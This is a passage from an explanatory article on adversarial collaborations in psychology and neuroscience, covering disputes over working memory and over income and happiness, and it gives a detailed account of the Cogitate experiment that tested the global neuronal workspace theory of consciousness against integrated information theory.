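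- Nelson Cowan sees working memory as the currently active part of long-term memory. Its focus of attention holds three to five items, and the items to remember share that space with whatever else the person is doing.

All three theories can predict interference under some conditions. Logie's theory allows for it when a list is too long for the verbal store, because people then hold the extra items in visual or other forms, which impairs other processing. Evidence of interference alone would therefore not refute any of the theories, so the researchers had to preregister what each one predicted for particular conditions.

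Participants saw or heard a string of letters, checked simple sums, and then recalled the letters in order. They also did each task alone. In some conditions, they repeated an irrelevant word aloud to block silent rehearsal. The researchers first measured how much each person could manage and set both tasks at that level. Otherwise, a laboratory that recruited people with good memories might find no interference where another found plenty. The researchers ran every experiment in parallel in two laboratories that had previously reported contrasting results, using identical equipment and software.

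Across four experiments, doing sums consistently made recall of the letters worse, while remembering the letters had little or no effect on the sums. The first result is hard to reconcile with a theory with separate components, and the second with theories in which both tasks compete for attention. Each theory predicted only part of this pattern.

### Income and happiness

Two decades after the Linda study, Kahneman entered another collaboration, over one of his own findings. In 2010, he and the economist Angus Deaton had analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that asked Americans whether they had felt emotions such as happiness, sadness and worry during much of the previous day. Average happiness rose with income and then levelled off at a widely quoted $75,000, which was only the midpoint of an income band from $60,000 to $90,000.

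Matthew Killingsworth instead prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021), he found that each doubling of income was associated with roughly the same rise in happiness, both above and below $80,000.

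Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalysed the phone data in *Income and emotional well-being*, with Mellers as facilitator. They first agreed that both findings were valid and that Killingsworth had the better measure, so the levelling off should appear somewhere in his data. They guessed that it was confined to an unhappy minority. To check, they used quantile regression, which tracks a chosen percentile at each income instead of the average. The 15th percentile, for example, is the level that 15 per cent of people at that income fall below.

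At the 15th percentile, the slope was 1.90 for incomes up to $100,000 and 0.34 above that, and the second slope was not significantly different from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope hardly changed (1.33 and 1.21). At the 85th, it became steeper above $100,000, which nobody had expected. Killingsworth's line was therefore straight partly because the bends at low and high percentiles offset each other.

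The collaborators also worked out how each study had missed this. At high incomes, the average score for positive feelings on the Gallup questions was 89 per cent of the maximum, so the questions could identify unhappy people but could not distinguish degrees of happiness among everyone else. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, not at whether the distribution changed shape as income rose. Kahneman gave up the claim of a general plateau, and Killingsworth accepted one for the least happy 15 to 20 per cent. Deaton took no part, and the paper includes a note that readers should not assume he endorses it. The disputed effect was small, with median happiness at incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differing by about five points out of 100.

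Arslan (2024), who was not part of the collaboration, objects in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* that the collaborators took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from Killingsworth's data. They then fitted separate lines on either side of it. The two lines need not meet, and for the unhappiest 15 per cent they imply a sudden jump in happiness at $100,000, which does not fit the collaborators' story. Arslan calls that story "conciliatory, but only thinly linked to the presented statistical evidence".

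Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, praise the attempt but dispute the claim that more money relieves the suffering of unhappy people up to a point. The claim holds only if, among other things, people keep roughly the same happiness rank whatever their income, but the unhappiest people at $150,000 may be quite different from the unhappiest at $50,000. Killingsworth and colleagues state that they only describe associations, but they open by asking whether larger incomes "make people happier".

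The 2001 protocol would have put the data under the arbiter's control, but in this case Killingsworth, one of the two disputants, did the analysis. The team posted the person-level data publicly, so outsiders can check the analysis.

### Did anyone change their mind?

In *How Do Scientific Views Change?*, Cowan and colleagues (2020) draw on their experience of the working-memory project. They conclude that a collaboration will not usually persuade senior researchers to abandon a favoured theory for a rival one. They also conclude that it pushes researchers towards more similar versions of their theories, because they all have to explain the same agreed evidence.

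Three members of the 2018 team, including Barrouillet, contributed to *Quantifying resource sharing in working memory* (Pougeon, Camos and colleagues, 2024). They still study how storage and processing share a resource, but they now express performance as a proportion of each participant's best. Doherty and colleagues wrote in 2018 that adjusting tasks to each person's ability was common in laboratories on Logie's side and unusual elsewhere. The collaboration may have prompted the change, though the researchers could also have made it on their own.

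The kind of dispute seems to matter more than how willing the parties are. Latham and Erez disagreed because of something an experimenter said, which either laboratory could change and test. Killingsworth and Kahneman disagreed because of how they had measured and analysed happiness, and neither had to give up a theory of the mind to accept the answer. The Linda and working-memory disputes were about how the mind works, and the researchers made concessions but kept their theories. Disputes about theories of consciousness are closer to these last two. Logie (2023), in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, adds that rival theories may address different levels of explanation, in which case they may be compatible. He also thinks averaging over participants can mislead, because people use different strategies for the same task.

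Outsiders can learn from a collaboration even if its participants do not change their minds. After 2001, any researcher using the Linda problem had reason to check the filler items, and theorists of working memory have had, since 2018, a set of results that three rival camps helped to produce. But four published cases are a small sample, and they probably make the method look better than it is, because people who agree to work with an opponent are likely to be more open to persuasion than those who refuse, and collaborations that collapse may never be published.

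In *Keep Your Enemies Close* (2022), the psychologists Cory Clark, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues argue that open-science rules still let researchers define and measure a concept in ways that protect their preferred theory. An opponent who helps design the study can object before the data come in. Because researchers are often reluctant to volunteer, Clark and her colleagues want journals to make the method routine by building it into peer review. Tetlock has also worked on an adversarial collaboration about AI risk.

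The weakness in this argument is that opponents catch only the assumptions they disagree on. Kahneman and Killingsworth had both relied on averages for years, and they looked further only when they could not explain a conflict between their results. They then settled on a threshold that neither had reason to question, and Arslan, who had no part in the dispute, challenged it.

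## Designing the joint test, 2018 to 2022

Kahneman also advised the team that tested GNWT against IIT. Their project, Cogitate, began in March 2018 with a two-day meeting at the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle. The Templeton World Charity Foundation organised the meeting and later funded the project, the first in a series it calls Structured Adversarial Collaborations. The group took almost five years after that meeting to register its final plan, partly because of the pandemic.

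### Who took part

Stanislas Dehaene represented GNWT, and Giulio Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly represented IIT. Dehaene is a co-inventor on a patent for monitoring consciousness, and Koch and Tononi have a financial interest in a company developing a device to detect consciousness in patients. They declare that these interests do not conflict with the study.

Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, who championed neither theory, led the project and did much of what an arbiter does under Kahneman's rules. With the proponents and a few others, including the philosophers David Chalmers and Francis Fallon, they looked for points where the two theories implied different results. According to COGITATE, the project's website, the proponents agreed to the experimental protocols and a set of outcomes that would support or challenge their theories.

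A consortium of researchers who champion neither theory then collected and analysed the data. Yale and the Donders Institute in the Netherlands ran the fMRI, Birmingham and Peking University ran the MEG, and New York University, Harvard and Wisconsin ran the iEEG.

The separation was slightly incomplete. In the project's own history, Ferrante and colleagues list Boly as both a proponent of IIT and principal investigator at the Wisconsin site. She also advised on methods, as did Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos, who later helped to write the proponents' comments on the results. Other people made the Wisconsin recordings, researchers from New York and Harvard supervised the iEEG team, and Ferrante and colleagues credit no proponent with data analysis. Boly's double role probably made little difference to the results, but a sceptic of IIT would want to know about it.

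### Registering the plan in stages

The first version of the plan dates from January 2019, and Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published it as *Preregistration file*. Dehaene, Koch and Tononi, the best-known advocates of the two theories, are among its thirteen authors. The team initially kept the file under embargo on the Open Science Framework, an online repository, so its date was fixed but outsiders could not read it until the embargo ended.

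During 2019, the three leaders ran pilot studies of behaviour and eye movements and amended the plan. They registered further changes after trying out the experiment in the laboratories, and froze the registered files before collecting data. The pandemic interrupted data collection in early 2020. In 2021 the team made version 3 of the plan public, and finished the MEG and fMRI recordings over the following months.

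The early versions fixed the design, the predictions and what each outcome would mean, but Melloni and colleagues deliberately left the details of the analysis open. Brain recordings can be processed in many defensible ways, and the team wanted to find out which worked on data from this experiment. They planned to choose their methods using part of the data, register them, and then apply them unchanged to the rest.

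The team presented early results at a conference in Amsterdam in July 2022. After analysing the data set aside for choosing methods, they registered the final plan, version 4, in December 2022. The registration came after the MEG and fMRI recordings but before the decisive analysis, so outsiders have to trust that nobody had analysed the data reserved for it early.

### Pictures that everybody could see

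Participants watched a sequence of grey pictures, one at a time, at the centre of a screen. The pictures were faces, objects, letters and false fonts, which are shapes that resemble letters but belong to no alphabet. Each category had 20 identities, such as 20 different faces. Half of the pictures showed a front view, and the rest were turned 30 degrees to the left or right. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. All had the same brightness and size, about 6 centimetres across on a screen 57 centimetres away.

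Ferrante and colleagues use the *Mona Lisa* to explain why they varied category, identity, orientation and duration separately. Someone looking at the painting sees a face, recognises a particular woman, notices which way she is turned, and keeps seeing all this for as long as they look. A theory of what makes a content conscious should account for each of these aspects.

Each block of trials began with an instruction to look for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, and to press a button when either appeared in any orientation. Faces and objects were then relevant to the task, while letters and false fonts were irrelevant. In other blocks the targets were a letter and a false font, and the roles reversed. Participants might therefore need to check a face against the target in one block but only see the same face in the next.

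This arrangement addresses the problem with asking people to report what they see. Both sides claimed that conscious content should be present in their favoured region whatever the person is doing. The team trained a classifier to tell faces from objects on trials where they were irrelevant to the task and tested it on trials where they were relevant, and vice versa. A classifier that depended on task-specific brain activity would do badly on the other kind of trial. The team never trained a classifier to tell faces from letters, because only one of the two was relevant in any block, and the classifier might have learned that difference instead.

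People might have ignored the irrelevant pictures so thoroughly that they did not consciously see them. To rule this out, the team ran a separate experiment with a surprise memory test. Participants remembered irrelevant pictures about as well as relevant ones, and with similar confidence.

### One trial

In a block whose targets are a face and an object, a letter might appear in front view for 1.5 seconds. The participant keeps their eyes on a mark at the centre of the screen and does not respond, because the letter is not a target. A blank screen fills the remaining half-second of the two-second trial. Another gap of random length follows, so that the pictures do not arrive in a regular rhythm. This gap averages 0.4 seconds in the MEG and iEEG versions, and about 3 seconds in the fMRI version because the blood response is slow. A full session had 1,440 trials in MEG, 720 in iEEG and 576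 in fMRI.

Dehaene predicted that the letter would set off a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after it appeared. Activity there would then fall almost to its resting level until a second burst when the letter vanished. IIT's proponents predicted that a pattern specific to the letter would persist in the posterior cortex for the full 1.5 seconds and then end.

The team compared brain activity in four time windows, measured from the moment the picture appears. The table shows which theory's proponents expected activity in that theory's part of the brain during each window.

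| Picture shown for | 0.3–0.5 s | 0.8–1.0 s | 1.3–1.5 s | 1.8–2.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Both | GNWT | Neither | Neither |
| 1.0 s | Both | IIT | GNWT | Neither |
| 1.5 s | Both | IIT | IIT | GNWT |

Using three durations makes it possible to tell whether a late burst is a response to the picture's disappearance or a delayed response to its appearance. A burst caused by the disappearance must come later when the picture is shown for longer.

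### What each side committed to

Melloni and colleagues list five points on which the theories diverge. Three became the main predictions of the first experiment. Testing another, about brain activity just before a picture appears, requires pictures that people sometimes miss, so the team left it to a second experiment. The remaining one, about which brain areas respond to a picture regardless of the task, became an additional fMRI analysis that was not critical for either theory.

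| Prediction | Theory | What its proponents expected | What would count against it | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | GNWT | The prefrontal cortex carries both category and orientation, whatever the task | A classifier cannot read one or both of them there | Yes |
| Decoding | IIT | Decoding works best from the posterior cortex, and prefrontal signals add nothing | A classifier cannot read one or both of them from the posterior cortex, or does better with prefrontal signals added | No |
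| Maintenance | GNWT | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when a picture appears and again when it vanishes | These brief responses are missing | Yes |
| Maintenance | IIT | Posterior activity and the information in it last as long as the picture | Lasting activity or lasting information is missing | Yes |
| Synchrony | GNWT | Areas specialised for faces or objects synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex | No such synchrony between about 0.3 and 0.5 s | Yes |
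| Synchrony | IIT | The same specialised areas synchronise with early visual areas for as long as the picture lasts | No such sustained synchrony | Yes |

IIT's proponents objected that a classifier measures only what an outsider can extract, so decoding was non-critical for IIT. GNWT therefore had three critical predictions and IIT had two.

For a theory to pass the decoding test, its predictions had to hold for category in at least one pair (faces against objects, or letters against false fonts) and for orientation in at least one category. Ferrante and colleagues point out that requiring both makes failure more likely, because two results together can't be more probable than either one alone, as in the Linda problem. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the requirement more loosely, as though success on either feature were enough to avoid failure.

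The team also tested whether a classifier improves when it receives prefrontal signals in addition to posterior ones. An improvement would challenge IIT, but a lack of improvement would not challenge GNWT, because in that theory the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information that already exists elsewhere. For this test, the two sides had to agree on the boundaries of the prefrontal cortex. The team left out the inferior frontal sulcus because it was also on an extended list of regions for IIT.

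For maintenance, the team looked at both the strength of activity and the information it carries. They fitted several statistical models to the activity at each electrode and checked which described the data best. The models included one in which activity lasts as long as the picture, one in which it returns after the picture vanishes, and some that assume neither theory.

To study the information, they measured how much more the activity pattern differed between two categories than within one, for every pair of moments in the trial. They compared the resulting grid with the one each theory implied, and counted a prediction as fulfilled if the grid from a theory's own region matched that theory's version significantly better than its rival's. This test and the activity test were both critical for IIT, but only the activity test was critical for GNWT, because specific content is hard to detect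 when a picture vanishes. Dehaene's side expected a burst at that moment, although one passage in the protocol says only that it would "possibly" occur.

The registered measure of synchrony was pairwise phase consistency. On each trial, researchers calculate the lag between the rhythms in two areas, expressed as an angle θ. They then compare the lags from every pair of trials, j and k:

PPC = average of cos(θⱼ − θₖ) over all pairs of trials

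Lags of 40 and 50 degrees on two trials differ by 10 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.98, while lags of 40 and 220 degrees give −1. The average cosine is 1 if the lag is the same on every trial and close to zero if the lags are random, because the cosines cancel out. The team then compared synchrony for faces and objects, because both theories imply that an area specialised for faces should synchronise more with its partner areas when the person sees a face.

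Each theory made predictions about its own brain region, so both could pass or both could fail. Both would pass if the prefrontal cortex became briefly active at each change while the posterior cortex stayed active throughout. The results would favour one theory over the other only if its predictions held and the other's failed.

### Pass, fail and challenge

Melloni and colleagues sorted the possible outcomes in advance by colour. Green means the result fits the prediction, red means it is negative, and yellow means it is negative but less conclusive, because a limit of the instruments or the analysis might explain it. The colours correspond roughly to the three verdicts they say a theory can receive (pass, fail or challenge). The distinction between red and yellow matters most for iEEG, because its coverage is patchy.

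The published paper does not keep strictly to this terminology. Ferrante and colleagues write that a theory would "fail" the decoding test but would be "challenged" if its critical predictions about maintenance or synchrony did not come true. Readers therefore cannot tell how serious a negative result is from the word alone, and have to check whether the prediction was critical and how well the instruments could have detected the effect.

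The team also planned how to combine results from different instruments. They would test predictions about timing with MEG and iEEG, because fMRI is too slow. Following the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, they treated failed predictions as more informative than successful ones. But they had no formula for combining the results and set no number of failures at which a theory's proponents would have to abandon it. Ferrante and colleagues concede that the field still needs a formal way to weigh such results.

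### Safeguards

The team kept the theories' proponents out of data collection and analysis to reduce bias and explanations invented after the fact. The published protocol by Melloni and colleagues had been less strict, and included "the two theory leaders" in the group that would analyse the data. The proponents did help choose the brain regions before the analysis, and they learned the full results at a meeting of the whole consortium in Paris.

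At least two laboratories used each method, so that a result caused by a quirk of one scanner or one group of participants would not go unnoticed. Melloni and colleagues planned a sample for each laboratory that was 2.5 times the usual size for such studies, which is about 20 people for fMRI or MEG and 10 for iEEG. They calculated that, even if they lost a fifth of their participants to poor recordings, they would have a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

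The most important safeguard was to settle the analysis on one part of the data and run the final test on the rest. Researchers who try ten independent analyses on data with no real effect, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, have a 40 per cent chance of at least one. If they then repeat only the most promising analysis on new data, the chance of a false alarm there is 5 per cent. The protocol had proposed splitting the data in half, but the team eventually used one third to settle the analysis and two thirds for the final test. For instance, the team used the smaller part of the MEG data to choose which areas to include in decoding, keeping those that responded strongly to the pictures.

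| Method | Took part | Used to settle the analysis | Used in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 120 | 35 | 73 |
| MEG | 102 | 32 | 65 |
| iEEG | 34 | None set aside | Up to 32 |

The team excluded the missing participants mostly because they moved too much in the scanner, performed the task poorly or produced incomplete data. In the fMRI and MEG studies, participants had to spot at least 80 per cent of the targets and raise false alarms on no more than 20 per cent of other pictures. The limits for iEEG patients, who were in hospital awaiting surgery, were 70 and 30 per cent, and the team kept three patients who narrowly missed them.

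The iEEG data were an exception to the split. The protocol had aimed for 50 patients, but such patients are rare, and the pandemic made them harder to recruit. Electrode coverage also differs from patient to patient, so an analysis tuned to a third of the sample, about 11 people, might not have suited the other 21. The team instead pooled electrodes across patients and analysed them as if they came from a single "super participant".

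The iEEG results are therefore less protected than the rest, even though iEEG is the most precise of the three instruments and both sides' predictions about timing and synchrony rely heavily on it. The team tested its iEEG classifiers on trials left out of their training, which prevents a classifier from succeeding by memorising its examples. It does not prevent researchers from choosing, among many reasonable methods, the one that happens to work on these patients. The MEG data offer a partial check because the team tested the same predictions on 65 people whose recordings had not been used to choose the methods, though MEG locates signals less precisely.

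## What the experiment found

Each theory passed some of its tests and failed others. As both sides had predicted, a classifier could distinguish faces from objects using signals from either the posterior or the prefrontal cortex, whatever the participant was doing. Dehaene had also predicted a prefrontal response when a picture vanished, and IIT's proponents had predicted lasting synchrony within the posterior cortex. The registered analyses found neither.

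### Participants and performance

Ferrante and colleagues recruited 256 people, but each result is based on far fewer, partly because they used a third of the fMRI and MEG data to settle the methods.

| Method | Recruited | Analysed for decoding | Analysed for maintenance | Analysed for synchrony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 120 | 73 | Not used | 70 |
| MEG | 102 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| iEEG | 34 | 29 | 28 to 31 | 4 to 19 |

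Few iEEG patients were included in the synchrony analysis because each needed electrodes that happened to lie in both of the areas being compared. Surgeons had implanted 4,057 electrodes in the 32 patients with usable data, and 3,512 of these were free of epileptic activity and electrical noise.

Nobody in the MEG group took part in the fMRI or iEEG studies, according to *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, a 2026 description of the MEG recordings. A result found with MEG and either of the other methods has therefore been replicated in new people, but a difference between them could come from the instruments or from the participants.

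Participants did the task well, spotting 97 per cent of the targets on average and raising false alarms on 1.5 per cent of the other pictures. The iEEG patients did slightly worse, at 94 and 4 per cent. Ferrante and colleagues found no reliable differences between laboratories using the same method. False alarms were more common for pictures in the relevant categories (1.7 per cent) than in the irrelevant ones (0.7 per cent), so the instructions changed how people treated the pictures. People also kept their eyes equally close to the centre of the screen in both conditions during the first half-second, so eye movements are unlikely to explain differences between the conditions.

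### Faces, objects and orientation

In the registered decoding test, classifiers distinguished faces from objects across the two task conditions in both theories' regions, with all three methods. The table also gives the results for face orientation, which was never relevant to the task.

| What the classifier had to tell apart | Method | Chance | Posterior cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
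| Faces from objects | iEEG | 50% | Over 95% | About 70% |
| Faces from objects | MEG | 50% | Above chance | Above chance |
| Faces from objects | fMRI | 50% | About 75% | About 60% |
| Left, right and front views of faces | iEEG | 33% | About 95% | Not above chance |
| Left, right and front views of faces | MEG | 33% | About 75% | 35% |
| Left, right and front views of faces | fMRI | 33% | About 45% | Not above chance |

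The percentages are not comparable between methods. For the posterior orientation scores in iEEG and MEG, the team averaged several trials of the same kind before classifying them, which reduces noise and raises accuracy. In fMRI they used a "searchlight", a sphere with a radius of 4 millimetres that they moved through the brain, training a new classifier at each position. A sphere that small contains less information than hundreds of electrodes.

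The team also used the iEEG classifiers to measure how long the information lasted. They trained a classifier at one moment and tested it at every other moment, so accuracy stayed high only while the pattern of activity stayed similar. In the posterior cortex, the classifiers worked for about as long as the picture was on the screen, but in the prefrontal cortex they worked for only about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. MEG showed the same contrast. Each side had predicted roughly this timing for its own region.

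In the fMRI searchlight analysis, the prefrontal information was only in the middle and inferior frontal cortex, while the posterior information was widespread. Results for letters against false fonts were similar to those for faces against objects.

The results for orientation distinguished between the theories. Classifiers could decode the orientation of faces, letters and false fonts from the posterior cortex, but not the orientation of objects. In the prefrontal cortex, neither iEEG nor fMRI found orientation information for any category, and Bayes factors for faces mostly favoured its absence. In iEEG, the Bayes factor for absence (BF₀₁) was between 5.11 and 8.65. In fMRI, between 34 and 55 per cent of prefrontal voxels (the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain) had a BF₀₁ above 3, between 1 and 9 per cent supported the presence of orientation information, and the rest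 were inconclusive.

These Bayes factors are firmer evidence against a strong signal than against a weak one. For iEEG, Ferrante and colleagues compared guessing with an alternative on which every accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent was equally probable beforehand. Each patient saw 160 faces that were not targets. As a rough illustration, suppose a classifier gets 61 right, which is 38 per cent, where chance is 33 per cent. The probability of exactly that score is about 0.029 for a guesser and about 0.0062 on the alternative, which makes all 161 possible scores equally probable.

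BF₀₁ = 0.029 / 0.0062 ≈ 4.7

A classifier slightly better than chance could therefore still produce a Bayes factor near the lowest reported value. In the posterior cortex, accuracy reached about 95 per cent. The iEEG data are good evidence that the prefrontal cortex does not carry orientation in the same way, but weaker evidence against a faint signal there.

MEG did detect a faint signal, at 35 per cent, but it may have leaked from the back of the head. Ferrante and colleagues checked for leakage using the 32 people from the earlier phase, with mixed results. Prefrontal activity peaked about a tenth of a second after posterior activity, which is hard to explain by leakage alone. But accuracy in telling faces from objects was highest at the back and lowest at the front, with a similar time course throughout, as expected if a posterior signal were spreading forward in the reconstruction.

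GNWT's result on this critical prediction depends on those two percentage points. The registered rule required information about both category and orientation, so a reader who attributes the MEG signal to leakage would have to conclude that GNWT failed. The paper's summary instead classes the orientation result as inconclusive and the prediction as partly supported. IIT passed because the posterior cortex carried both kinds of information.

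### Adding prefrontal signals

The team then trained classifiers on posterior signals alone and on posterior and prefrontal signals together. Adding the prefrontal signals did not improve accuracy in iEEG or MEG, and sometimes reduced it. The Bayes factors below favour no improvement.

| | iEEG | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Faces against objects | 19,400 | 3.05 |
| Letters against false fonts | 191,000 | 4.70 |
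| Face orientation | 1,205 | 3.26 |

The very large iEEG values are weaker evidence than they seem, because the posterior classifiers already identified faces and objects more than 95 per cent of the time and had little room to improve. Adding signals that carry little information can also make a classifier worse by adding noise, as IIT's proponents had expected, and a fall in accuracy counts heavily against an improvement. MEG left more room for improvement, at least for orientation, and there the evidence only just passes the threshold of 3.

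In fMRI, which was non-critical here, adding prefrontal signals raised accuracy by 1.2 per cent under one way of combining the two regions but not under the other. By prior agreement, this test could only have counted against IIT, and it did not.

### Activity that lasts as long as the picture

To test maintenance, the team focused on pictures irrelevant to the task, because task demands should interfere least there. At each iEEG electrode, they fitted models to high-gamma activity in three windows, starting 0.8, 1.3 and 1.8 seconds after the picture appeared, and compared the fits.

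The comparison used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for extra parameters, so that a lower score is better. A difference in BIC converts into an approximate Bayes factor:

BF₀₁ ≈ exp((BIC of the theory's model − BIC of a simpler model) / 2)

A BF₀₁ of 3 thus corresponds to a BIC difference of about 2.2 points in favour of the simpler model.

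| | Posterior cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes analysed | 657 | 655 |
| Electrodes that responded to the pictures | 194 | 123 |
| Electrodes with the pattern predicted for that region | 25 | 0 |

In the posterior cortex, 25 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was shown, as IIT's proponents had predicted. Twelve did so for every category of picture and were mostly in early visual areas, such as the pole of the occipital lobe. The other 13 did so only for particular categories, mostly faces, and were in the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. Lasting responses to pictures would be expected in these areas, so the 25 are unlikely to be flukes.

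The electrodes that stayed active for as long as the picture was shown made up under 4 per cent of the posterior electrodes and 13 per cent of those that responded to pictures. Only 8 of the 53 face-selective electrodes stayed active that long, mostly in the lateral fusiform gyrus, a fold that responds strongly to faces. Most of the others responded only briefly when the face appeared. IIT passed because its proponents had committed to predicting lasting activity for at least one feature of the pictures, without saying how many electrodes should show it. Ferrante and colleagues say the result suggests a sparse neural substrate.

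### The missing response in the prefrontal cortex

Of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, 123 responded when a picture appeared, 24 of them only to particular categories. None responded both when the picture appeared and when it vanished, at the times Dehaene had predicted. The Bayes factor (BF₀₁) was above 3 at every electrode, favouring simpler models over the GNWT model.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper on gaps in how researchers measure consciousness, concludes from two findings that a lack of sensitivity cannot explain this null result. The same models found the pattern of paired responses at 10 electrodes in visual areas outside the prefrontal cortex, so the analysis could detect it when it was present. The prefrontal electrodes were also working, since many responded strongly when the same pictures appeared.

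That conclusion is a little too strong. The visual cortex may respond more strongly than the prefrontal cortex when a picture disappears, so the models' success in the visual cortex does not guarantee that they would detect a weaker prefrontal response. The electrodes also sampled only parts of the prefrontal cortex. The controls do establish that the models would very probably have detected a response to the picture's disappearance if it had been comparable to the response to its appearance.

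The team also ran exploratory analyses that it had not registered. In one, it trained classifiers to decode how long a picture was shown, without assuming any particular time course. The team found a single electrode that responded to both the appearance and the disappearance of pictures, but about 0.15 seconds after each event, earlier than the predicted 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The electrode was in the inferior frontal sulcus, which the team had left out of the combined decoding test.

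Results were less clear in the alpha band (8 to 13 cycles per second), where activity tends to fall when neurons fire more. No prefrontal electrode showed the GNWT pattern in this band either. In MEG, the pattern did appear in the anterior cingulate cortex, which is part of the prefrontal region the theories' proponents had agreed on. But it also appeared in posterior areas and changed with the analysis settings, so Ferrante and colleagues could not rule out leakage and treated the result as inconclusive.

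The MEG data did not support IIT here either. Gamma-band signals (60 to 90 cycles per second) were strong in the posterior cortex, but neither theory's model fitted any of the 15 posterior or 11 prefrontal areas (BF₀₁ was above 3 in all of them). IIT's success on lasting activity therefore comes entirely from iEEG, the one method for which the team had set no data aside.

### Information that lasts as long as the picture

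The team also tested whether the information lasted, by comparing the patterns for faces and objects at every pair of moments. This test was critical only for IIT. They used pictures shown for 1.5 seconds, the duration at which the theories differ most.

In the posterior cortex, the difference between faces and objects lasted as long as the picture was shown, and the results matched the grid implied by IIT significantly better than the one implied by GNWT. In the prefrontal cortex, the difference appeared after the picture did but did not return when the picture vanished. This was true even when faces and objects were relevant to the task, although the difference was then stronger and lasted longer.

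The team ran three exploratory checks that gave GNWT's prediction a better chance of being confirmed. They selected the most informative electrodes, allowed for an earlier response to the picture's disappearance, and trained classifiers on activity aligned to the moment it disappeared. None revealed the predicted pattern. Ferrante and colleagues add that two independent studies using similar methods had results consistent with theirs.

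IIT's pass has exceptions. The posterior difference between letters and false fonts largely lasted when the symbols were relevant to the task, but when they were irrelevant, it was significant only for a short time after they appeared. Both sides had agreed that conscious content should be present whatever the task, so this result fits IIT less well than the one for faces and objects.

The other exceptions concern finer details of the pictures.

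| Information | Posterior cortex (iEEG) | Prefrontal cortex (iEEG) |
|---|---|---|
| Faces against objects | Lasted as long as the picture | Only after the picture appeared |
| Identity, such as which object | Present for objects, letters and false fonts, but not for faces | None found |
| Orientation of faces | Weak, and gone after about 0.5 seconds | None found |

The identity test had less data than the others, with only three presentations of each picture per patient. The team pooled pictures shown for 1.0 and 1.5 seconds and cut the longer ones to match, so the test covers only the first second. It did not find face identity even in the posterior cortex, which suggests that the method may miss information that is present. The same null result in the prefrontal cortex is therefore weaker evidence that identity information is absent there.

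The orientation result is harder to dismiss, because classifiers had read orientation from the posterior cortex with all three methods. Someone who looks at a face for 1.5 seconds keeps seeing which way it is turned. If the posterior cortex specifies that experience for its whole duration, as IIT's proponents claim, the information about orientation should not have disappeared after half a second. The same kind of analysis in MEG supported neither theory for category, identity or orientation.

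### Synchrony: the registered measure

Both theories made critical predictions about synchrony, and both predictions did badly. The team calculated pairwise phase consistency between face- or object-selective areas and either the early visual areas (V1 and V2) or the prefrontal cortex, using task-irrelevant pictures shown for 1.0 or 1.5 seconds.

IIT's proponents expected gamma synchrony with V1 and V2 to last as long as the picture. In iEEG, synchrony increased only at low frequencies (2–25 Hz) and ended within 0.75 seconds. The increase came mostly from the response that follows every picture at a fixed delay, and no significant synchrony remained when the team removed this response. BF₀₁ ranged from 1.15 to 4.9, so the evidence against the predicted synchrony was moderate at best and sometimes negligible.

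Dehaene expected brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex between about 0.3 and 0.5 seconds. In iEEG, the team found no such synchrony for faces or objects (BF₀₁ 2.62 to 5.32). In MEG, areas that responded to faces synchronised with V1 and V2 and with the prefrontal cortex, but again early, at low frequencies, and mostly because of the fixed response to each picture. In the gamma band, every MEG Bayes factor for no synchrony was above 3.

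These null results are less informative than the one for the missing prefrontal response, since no control elsewhere in the brain showed that the measure could detect the predicted kind of synchrony. Ferrante and colleagues chose the measure, even though estimates of phase are noisy, because it fitted the mechanisms that the theories' proponents describe.

### Synchrony: the exploratory measure

After the registered measure supported neither theory, the team tried dynamic functional connectivity, which detects whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together, regardless of phase. They first removed the fixed response to each picture, so that a shared reaction to the stimulus would not count as communication.

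In iEEG, the prefrontal cortex was now connected to both face-selective and object-selective areas, in the gamma band and in the time window that Dehaene had predicted. V1/V2 was connected to object-selective areas, but only briefly. There was little sign that V1/V2 was connected to face-selective areas, but the Bayes factor for no connection was 1.3, which is no evidence either way. In MEG, face-selective areas were briefly connected to both the prefrontal cortex and V1/V2, but at lower frequencies, and object-selective areas were connected to neither.

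This analysis fits GNWT better than IIT, but it didn't test the two theories equally well. Only 12 electrodes lay in V1 and V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The connections with V1 and V2 come from four patients, while those with the prefrontal cortex come from 19 patients for faces and 14 for objects. So few electrodes in V1 and V2 could easily miss a lasting connection in the posterior cortex.

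GNWT's success also deserves less weight than success on a registered measure, because the team chose the new measure after seeing the old one fail. However, Dehaene had fixed the time window and frequency range in advance, which left less freedom to find a favourable result by chance.

fMRI let the team examine the whole cortex evenly. They tested whether activity in other areas followed activity in the fusiform face area, a region specialised for faces, more closely when people saw faces than when they saw objects. It did in V1 and V2, in the inferior frontal gyrus (part of the prefrontal cortex) and in the intraparietal sulcus. Proponents of both theories could claim this as support, because fMRI is too slow to distinguish a brief connection from a lasting one.

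The team got this result by pooling relevant and irrelevant pictures. When they analysed the two separately, they found only weak clusters that were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also used a different correction from the registered one and listed this as a departure from the plan. For objects, they found no such connections, and the data supported their absence in 62 to 94 per cent of the voxels in the prefrontal areas.

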